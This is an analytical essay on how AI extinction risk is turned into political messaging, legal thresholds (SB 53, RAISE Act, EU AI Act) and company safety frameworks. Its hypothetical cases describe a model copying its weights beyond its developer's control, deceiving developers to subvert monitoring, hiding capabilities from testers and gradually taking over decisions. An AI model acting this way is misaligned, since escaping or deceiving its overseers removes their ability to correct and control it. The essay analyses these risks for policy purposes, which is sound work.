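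The charge is partly right. Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in or near policy jobs while evaluating a grant, thought many of them said only things they believed but left out beliefs that sounded too strange. His example was arguing for regulation of frontier AI because it could help somebody make a bioweapon. Commenters then argued over Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, who had answered "I don't know" when a senator asked a panel about apocalyptic risks from AI. One wrote that this was a lie by the essay's standard. Another thought Matheny took the question to be about timing. A third pointed out that the two witnesses before him had played down apocalyptic risk, and that he had avoided the question, which is hiding a view rather than lying about it. Tyre called the answer misleading at best, but only if Matheny believed what Tyre expected.

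The essay describes a real practice but exaggerates how common it is. Whether the practice is also bad strategy is a factual question, and experienced people expected bluntness to fail. One commenter recalled that just before the 2023 pause letter was published, a senior figure in AI governance called the letter stupid and said it would make later policy work much harder.

### ControlAI's briefings

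ControlAI's staff heard a similar warning, that lawmakers would never support a statement with such strong wording, but they tried anyway. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she briefed over 70 British politicians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share from the House of Lords, and the rest from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly.

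She started with politicians known to be interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction and followed up relentlessly. Two people usually gave each briefing, which lasted 45 minutes. At the end, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested. About 80–85% of the politicians knew only a little about AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

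If García Martínez says that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener asks how, and she has to prove it without any authority of her own. So she reports instead that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and hands over the list of names. Some respond, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains what might worry the signatories. Developers train AI systems on data rather than writing them line by line, so they do not really understand how the systems work, and companies are making the systems increasingly autonomous. She sums up the first point as "AI is grown, not built", a slogan from a text by Leahy, Alfour and others.

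She also brings press cuttings, and polling in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must first show to be safe. When a politician suspects that chief executives are exaggerating to attract investors, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

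García Martínez's script relies on three heads of leading AI companies who acknowledged the risk, people the essay had attacked. One commenter had told Leahy and Alfour that their work would be far harder if no such leader acknowledged it. García Martínez follows the 2023 guide to terms in avoiding jargon such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", but the campaign centers on "superintelligence", which the guide rated among the worst words for this kind of audience. The guide seems to have been too pessimistic, at least about politicians who will listen to an explanation.

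### What the 48.5% counts

By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had worked on the campaign for sixteen months. Members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the assessment. They took their figures from ControlAI, recommend giving it more money, and disclose the conflict of interest.

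ControlAI reports that about 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support its campaign went on to sign. The rate excludes people who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting started. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a briefing, since including people who had already decided would inflate the rate. ControlAI reports more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78, so many of the 125 signatories probably signed in some other way.

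The rate excludes politicians who ignored the emails or declined to meet. Someone who gives strangers 45 minutes to talk about the dangers of AI is probably more curious or worried than the average colleague, and introductions from friendly politicians are likely to lead to more people of the same kind. If a hypothetical campaign writes to 600 politicians, 160 accept a meeting and 80 sign, it has converted half of those it met but only 13% of those it approached. The lower figure is a better guide to what would happen if the campaign approached every politician.

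ControlAI also had no comparison group of similar politicians who were asked for the same signature after a briefing of the same length about fraud or bioweapons. The results refute the warning that such strong wording would never win support, but they do not show that it wins more support than milder wording would. The rise in the signing rate from about a third in 2025 to nearly half the following year is also hard to interpret, because the staff had more practice, politicians could see more colleagues on the list, AI had advanced, and the two rates may not count the same people.

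The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks its recruitment speed at or near the top. ControlAI gained roughly 94 parliamentarians a year, while Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45. ControlAI compares less well when only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had around 46 after sixteen months. But most voters already wanted that referendum, and ControlAI's subject was new to nearly everyone it met.

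The campaign has also started in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, it reached staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, but only 18 members of Congress.

### What the signatories signed

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This only reports what other people said and is true whether or not the risk exists, so a parliamentarian who thinks extinction is far-fetched could sign it honestly. The paragraph also leaves out the original statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, on which Schneier had based his milder reading, so it makes the original signatories sound more united about extinction than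 they were.

In its second paragraph, the statement praises specialised AI for contributing to growth and public services, then makes its own claim about danger, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". "Would" is more confident than the "could" that many advocates write, but a security compromise might mean anything from a stolen database to human extinction. The last paragraph asks the UK government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems, but does not ask for a halt.

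Those who speak plainly of extinction also adapt their language for legislators. They attribute the word "extinction" to experts and make their own claim in terms that a defence committee would recognise. García Martínez says she relies on experts because listeners trust Hinton more than they trust her, and she tells readers that hiding a belief in extinction helps nobody. This is not lying by Leahy and Alfour's own test, because the politician hears about extinction early in the meeting and the statement does not hide it. Asking for regulation when the organisation wants to prevent superintelligence altogether is closer to what they criticised, unless the staff also explain that aim in the meeting.

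The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that policymakers accept even costly restrictions more readily once they see an issue as one of national security. Security wording also affects what people remember of the statement. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words", and two lines later says that more than 110 British supporters recognise superintelligence as "a national security threat". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed, wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined over 125 parliamentarians who recognised "a global and national security threat", so the total had apparently grown little, if at all, since May. Neither summary mentions extinction, though the first sentence of the statement does.

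Members of the House of Lords have handled the subject in a similar way. Lord Hunt called for a moratorium in February 2026. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he quotes Amodei on the possibility of "destroying all life on earth" and cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on autonomous systems that may evade human control. He himself argues that an arms race could make governments lose control of their military systems. The MI5 warning also came up in a Lords exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, in which the minister answered that existing regulators would deal with AI.

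Two Lords debates followed the briefings. In the earlier one, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer feared that there might be only five years left to act. In the later one, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones said that once a system surpasses people in every field "we will have lost the ability to control it at all", which is blunter than most briefings to ministers. He also quoted Amodei's remark that people understand about 3% of how current systems work, which García Martínez recommends as a talking point. The match is what one would expect from a successful briefing, but it does not prove that he got the remark from ControlAI, because it comes from a public podcast.

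### From signatures to legislation

Sobel acted on the concern on 18 March 2026 by proposing an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, NC12, which would have let the government take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors, most of them Labour, with two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru member and one independent.

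The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that something had compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of any one of these:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
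- significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Parliament would receive a report within seven days of a shutdown, and data centres would have to rehearse for one. The proposal does not use the word "extinction", but it includes "superintelligent AI" in a list of possible causes that ministers would have to report on every six months.

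Extinction would meet this definition, but a small risk of it might not. Bostrom's case for worrying about extinction depends on small probabilities of an enormous loss, and a one-in-a-thousand chance is probably not a "reasonable likelihood". The emergency must also involve an AI system that operators have made available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Read literally, this excludes a model that escapes during training, before release, which is close to the case that worries Leahy and Alfour most.

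The House of Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June, but it was among the amendments grouped for debate on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel speaking about data centres that day. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill: Remaining Stages* reports that MPs voted on three amendments. They rejected one, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, and another concerned a register of hostile foreign powers. There is no sign that NC12 entered the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* later reported that the government had rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI.

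The requests then went further. On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described it that day alongside a similar US bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that, a week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq thought it unlikely to go much further without government support.

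Leahy and Alfour would expect this sequence, in which a blunt claim attracts allies who then make demands that once sounded extreme. But events also explain part of it. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti himself says that Coxon's warning woke lawmakers up. Sobel had proposed his amendment months before either event, however, so the briefings had probably already found people ready to act when the news came. The briefings had not persuaded ministers. ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers, while AI companies had far more access to the ministers who decide what the government supports.

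### The message that came last

A test on the American public gave a discouraging result for messages about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

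The survey used maximum difference scaling, in which each respondent answered fifteen questions and saw each message about three times. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent marked the strongest and the weakest. A message's score rises when people mark it strongest and falls when they mark it weakest. Making people choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where respondents call everything important.

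Jobs scored highest and children next, and the three messages about children scored similarly. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

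The paper offers three psychological explanations: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers they cannot connect with their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred these from research on other subjects and have no direct experiment on AI. Their results count somewhat against the explanation about death, since weapons of mass destruction also kill people in large numbers and that theme beat three others. The explanation about people's own lives fits the ranking better.

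A forced choice measures only the relative strength of messages, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people who saw it alone, and the highest-ranked might persuade few. The test also used only three messages about existential risk, all respondents were American, and nobody had to contact a representative. The results are good evidence that a campaigner with one sentence for the general public should talk about jobs or children, but weak evidence about what to tell a legislator who has agreed to a meeting.

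### A sentence and a 45-minute meeting

The two results measure different things. ControlAI's politicians had chosen to attend, heard an argument backed by named experts, could ask questions, and then decided whether to sign one statement. The survey's respondents were a weighted sample of the public who read single messages, which were compared across six themes. A message about extinction can be less effective than one about jobs and still persuade a politician to sign when jobs are not an alternative.

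Both sources also describe the same obstacle. Respondents could not relate extinction to their own experience, and the politicians García Martínez met knew AI as something that writes mediocre recipes. She had most of an hour to explain why that experience was a poor guide, far longer than an advertisement allows. Even so, she did not rely on extinction alone. The polls she brought to meetings were about regulation and proof of safety, and the statement's claim concerned security. That is closer to the weapons theme, which did moderately well, than to the existential theme, which came last.

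An experiment could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. A campaign could randomly assign politicians who accept a meeting to a briefing that discusses extinction or to one of equal length that discusses only nearer-term harms, then make the same request of both groups. It should also check months later what the politicians remember, since someone who signs after the milder briefing might not know how large the advocate thinks the danger is.

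The choice also depends on what a campaign wants. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots linked to teenagers' suicides will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophes. They accept that it might lead only to age limits. A campaign for audits could well succeed faster this way than by arguing about extinction. This approach will not lead to a ban on superintelligence, because worry about chatbots harming teenagers gives a legislator no reason to vote for one.

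## How laws turn existential risk into thresholds

A legislator who accepts that AI could cause extinction still has to write a rule that a court can apply. If a statute simply forbade companies to create existential risks, a prosecutor would have to choose a defendant, prove that something had happened, and show that it was serious enough to break the law. Bostrom's definition, which covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, is little help here. Many companies and governments might have contributed to the loss, no witness could testify to lost potential, and nobody would be left to prosecute after an extinction.

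Drafters need a party to name, an event that somebody can prove, and a threshold for that event. In California's SB 53, the party is a company that trains a very large model, and the event is a single incident involving that model. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage to property. This can include incidents that don't threaten civilisation, and it could exclude a permanent loss of human control over the future if no single incident caused that much harm.

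### Four legal definitions

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed the earliest of the three American texts, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and ordered a report, which called for whistleblower protections and transparency, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which concerns "catastrophic risk".

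New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)* paraphrases as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. "High-impact" is a comparative term, because the Act applies it to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models"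 (quoted in Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*).

Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to look for systemic risks of any kind and always to assess those on a short list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the list.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | EU AI Act and Code |
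|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Legal status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Act in force; Code voluntary |
| Deaths or money | "Mass casualties" (undefined) or, except for weapons, at least $500 million of damage | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, not counting lost share value | Same as SB 53 | No minimum |
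| Causes that count | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Same as SB 53 | Open-ended, but companies must always assess CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation |
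| Single incident needed? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Escape of model weights is a safety incident if it raises the risk of critical harm | One of three causes, but the harm threshold still applies | Same as SB 53 | Always assessed, even if nobody is hurt |

Summaries of the American laws are often imprecise. CalMatters gives the threshold in SB 53 as "50 or more" casualties, but the law requires more than 50. More seriously, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists help with weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control alongside the 50 casualties, as if any one of them were enough. Under the statute, a risk must involve one of those three causes and also threaten harm on the required scale, so a model that evades control but could not plausibly hurt many people or destroy much property is not a catastrophic risk.

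Both state laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. If a military programme lost control of a frontier model while acting within the law, the danger would fall outside the definition, however many people it threatened. SB 1047 did not list this exclusion.

The bills differ more in what they require once a definition is met than in the numbers those definitions use. SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. Developers set the framework's capability thresholds themselves. If a developer complied fully and its model still contributed to a disaster, SB 53 would require it only to report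 the incident to the state, though other laws might make it liable for the deaths.

### How the numbers moved

As the bills advanced, these definitions changed in focus as well as strength. An early draft of SB 1047, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, focused on whether a developer could reasonably rule out that its model had a "hazardous capability", such as making a mass-casualty weapon significantly easier to build. By August 2024, legislators had moved the emphasis from the capability to the harm.

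An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 casualties, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would also have required outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version lowered the threshold to more than 50 casualties but kept only "single incident", so it covers smaller disasters but not harm spread across several incidents.

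An amendment broadened New York's definition. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original threshold as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage, through CBRN weapons or autonomous crime. The amendment roughly halved the number of people and added evasion of control as a third cause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, but now the developer need only "materially contribute" to it.

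Both states seem to have changed their numbers for political reasons rather than because of new evidence about danger. Scott Wiener sponsored both California bills, so a change of author cannot explain the difference between them. The veto of the first bill is a more likely cause, since he then needed one that the same governor would sign. Hochul, according to Mondaq, wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", so New York adopted California's choices, including the single-incident requirement. This resembles translation, but the drafters were adapting to what a governor would sign and what another state had enacted as much as to their audience's vocabulary.

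More states may follow. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits and takes effect at the start of 2027. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but New York was still preparing to enforce the act almost a year later. The state had opened a registration portal, and on 17 November 2026 its attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

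### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

These texts set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a definition of harm does not tell a company whether the law will apply to a model it is about to train. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is 10²⁶ in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as it was for the reporting duties in the 2023 US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

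A common rule of thumb for language models gives a sense of these numbers. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of text) that the developer trains it on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the European line. To reach the American one, a developer would need ten times as much, from a larger model, more text or both.

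SB 53 helps explain why legislators like to use computing power as a threshold. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power does well on all three criteria, and developers already budget for it in advance. A fixed threshold also keeps covering an old model after better ones appear, unlike a "match or exceed" definition.

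The computing power used to train a model is only an indirect measure of its danger, which depends on what the model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* acknowledges this limitation, calling the number an initial threshold that officials should adjust for better algorithms and hardware and supplement with capability tests. If developers can train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation in three years, a model as dangerous as one that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 3 × 10²⁵, and California's law would not apply to it.

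A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, among other remedies. A higher threshold would help limit the duties to the leading companies, but it would also miss more models that use better algorithms to reach dangerous abilities with less compute. To keep covering those abilities as training gets more efficient, officials would have to lower the threshold.

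Which of these is right depends on what makes a model dangerous. The Code's drafters wanted the duties to apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk one day, and that another law might then be needed. An old model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen stays dangerous however far it falls behind the frontier, so raising the threshold on schedule would not fix the "governance misspecification" that *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns about.

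Developers can also get a capable model while staying under the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Mondaq's account of the RAISE Act, written before the amendment was final, includes distilled models, but the amended definition does not mention them. Users can get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing power to work through a problem. A count of training operations does not include this computing power, though Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to consider it when they assess risks. Both state laws cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised system for designing molecules would be exempt however much computation went into it.

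SB 1047 also required that training cost more than $100 million. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost that much at a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations. If the price halved, a model would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to count, so the threshold would have risen as computing got cheaper. This would have spared small companies, but it would also have exempted more powerful models each year. SB 53 has no cost test. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company that trains a huge model does not have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

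European officials have more power than California's to correct mistakes. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ operations, using criteria that include its number of parameters and the size and quality of its training data. It can also amend the threshold. California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature. Developers in California therefore have more certainty, but a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside the law until legislators act.

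### Sixty deaths from a pathogen

Three hypothetical cases, all involving models large enough for the law to apply, show what the definitions cover. In the first, someone with little training uses a model to make a pathogen and releases it, killing 60 people.

The case fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act well, because 60 is above the threshold of 50 and help with a biological weapon is the first cause on the list. The state would still have to show that the help was expert-level, that the model materially contributed to the deaths, and that the same information was not publicly available in a substantially similar form. The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, or 72 hours in New York. If the outbreak still threatened lives, both states would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

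The earlier thresholds would have made this less certain. Under New York's original definition, the case would have counted only if at least 40 other people had been seriously injured. Under the single-incident rule, if the attacker released the pathogen twice, months apart, and killed 30 people each time, a lawyer could argue that neither incident met the threshold. The California draft that counted a "scheme, or course of conduct" would have let the state count the two incidents together.

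SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 60 casualties were enough. The EU avoids this problem by requiring providers to assess the risk of biological weapons whether or not anyone has died.

### An escape that hurts nobody

In the second case, a model copies its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. Engineers find the copies a week later and delete them all, and nobody is hurt.

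For people worried about existential risk, the escape of a model from its developer's control would be among the most important events a regulator could hear about. SB 1047 listed "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the attorney general if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but this would have been less useful after an escape because it covered only copies that the developer controlled.

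California and New York now require much more before an escape becomes a "critical safety incident". Stolen or leaked weights and loss of control count only if someone is injured or killed. The only category that might apply without an injury is for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer might therefore have to report the escape if the model hid its activity from the engineers, but probably not if it only used a password that somebody had left in a file.

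The state might still learn of the escape indirectly. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. An honest summary should mention the escape, but the developer writes it, and it is slower and vaguer than an incident report.

Loss of control is one of the risks that the EU Code requires providers to assess in every case, with no minimum level of harm. Providers might also have to report an escape if it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a deadline of five days for reporting such a breach.

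### A gradual transfer of power

Suppose that over twenty years companies hand over lending, hiring and investment to AI systems because the systems do these jobs better, and governments use them to write budgets and laws. Every step is legal, and most are popular. Eventually people cannot regain control of these decisions, because no one understands the systems well enough to replace them, and officials who try are outmanoeuvred. If this loss of control is permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though nobody has died.

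Neither state law applies. There is no single incident, and no weapon or crime is involved. A system that does what its user asked has not evaded control, even if the sum of all such systems leaves people powerless. The economic losses would add little toward the legal thresholds, because the laws count damage to property and expressly exclude falls in share value. A state also could not easily name a defendant, since the transfer involved thousands of companies and no one model caused it. For similar reasons, the laws do not cover Critch and Krueger's economy of automated corporations.

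SB 1047 came slightly closer to covering a permanent loss of self-government. It did not require a single incident, and its last category included other grave harms to public safety and security, so a determined attorney general might have argued that such a loss qualified. But the harm had to be comparable in severity to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and a covered model had to have caused or materially enabled it. A judge could also reasonably have thought that legislators meant something more like a disaster.

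European law most plausibly covers this case. Its definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harms to democratic processes as an example of the risks that companies should consider. Samwald and colleagues add that signatories should extrapolate from current rates of adoption when identifying risks, which is necessary for noticing a gradual transfer.

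Even so, this is not one of the risks that companies must always assess, so a company would have to identify it on its own. Each provider examines only the risks "stemming from the model" and might honestly conclude that its own model adds very little. The transfer might also depend on thousands of ordinary systems rather than on the high-impact capabilities that the Act requires a risk to involve. A regulator could demand that companies consider the risk, but would struggle to identify which company had failed to do so.

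### Early warnings and slow losses

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes legal definitions that extend the ordinary meaning of a word from those that narrow it. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" does both. It covers 51 serious injuries, which few people would call a catastrophe for civilisation, but it doesn't cover a permanent loss of self-government.

The low threshold has benefits. A weapon or hostile system capable of killing everyone could also kill 50 people, so the threshold covers many sudden routes to extinction as well as smaller disasters that might precede them. Officials can require a report without agreeing on the probability of extinction or waiting until it is obvious. Prosecutors also have a specific violation to prove. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the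 first time and $3 million after that, though companies of this size may easily afford those sums. Both states also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that publicly dismissed a danger its own tests had found could therefore break the law, but only if the danger met the legal definition of catastrophic risk.

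This narrowing matters most for losses that are permanent or unlikely. None of the American definitions treats permanent harm as worse than temporary harm. A billion dollars of damage counts even if insurers repay it within a year, but a leak of a dangerous model's weights, which cannot be undone, may go unreported until somebody is hurt. Irreversibility does affect a reporting deadline in the EU rules that BCLP describes, which require serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure to be reported within two days.

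SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but does not tell developers to weigh the probability of a harm against its size. Suppose one model has an even chance of contributing to 60 deaths, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 30 for the first and eight million for the second. A developer might still call the first risk material and the second too remote, much as a minister could under the "reasonable likelihood" test in amendment NC12. A court might disagree, since a small chance of an enormous harm can be material, but the definition would give it little guidance. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to resolve doubts about the Code's list of risks by considering both the probability and the severity of harm, which gives signatories more reason to take a small chance of extinction into account.

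Companies may devote their staff and tests to what they must report and neglect slower dangers, but the laws are too new to show whether this happens. California's duty to publish summaries of incident reports begins in January 2027, and New York's begins in January 2028. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders may learn how many incidents met the reporting threshold, but they will learn little from the summaries about dangers that companies ignored because they fell below it.

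The drafters are not to blame for every omission. A duty on one developer is a poor tool against a gradual transfer of power that no developer controls. Competition law or limits on what governments may delegate to machines would suit that problem better. A vague category such as SB 1047's "other grave harms" also makes it hard for companies to know what they must prevent. But the definitions could be easier to revisit. California's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model, but not of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend updates to any part of the state's law, starting with its report in 2028.

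## How companies restate existential risk in their own documents

These state laws require safety frameworks, which are policies that set the safeguards a model needs according to what it can do. Each company chooses its own thresholds. Companies also write incident reports, public essays and, when they sell shares, a prospectus. Engineers, regulators, voters and investors read these documents for different reasons, and the description of the danger varies considerably between them.

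### Capability levels

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all replace the question of whether AI will end civilisation with a question about what one model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, uses "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

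The harms these levels are meant to prevent are closer to those defined in a statute than to those Bostrom described. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also used the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, and included existential risk in its definition. By 2025, OpenAI was using the term "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures are far above the 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53, but a company that uses them puts extinction in the same category as any other event that exceeds them.

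The three companies differ more over loss of control. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's framework set thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research. OpenAI's 2025 version listed a model's ability to copy itself, hide its skills from testers or undermine safeguards as secondary research topics, and set no thresholds for them. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down, which is close to the older worry about losing control of AI.

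Like the low thresholds in state law, a test for smaller disasters should also catch a model that could kill everyone, unless the model hides what it can do or behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower humanity. Anthropic concedes part of this problem in its prospectus, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). It tells investors that models may notice when someone is testing them, and that this is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

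Companies can also rewrite their safety levels. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic replaced numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones in October 2024. Within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. Critics summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* add that Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to define each safety level before training models at the level below. A number chosen early can be a poor proxy, as the export controls on computers showed, so moving to qualitative thresholds does not always weaken a policy. But a company that grades itself against qualitative thresholds can more easily conclude that it has not crossed them.

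### One risk from test to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows how a company applies its framework. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the main obstacles to running cyberattacks at scale, and Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tests a model on hacking tasks to decide which rating fits.

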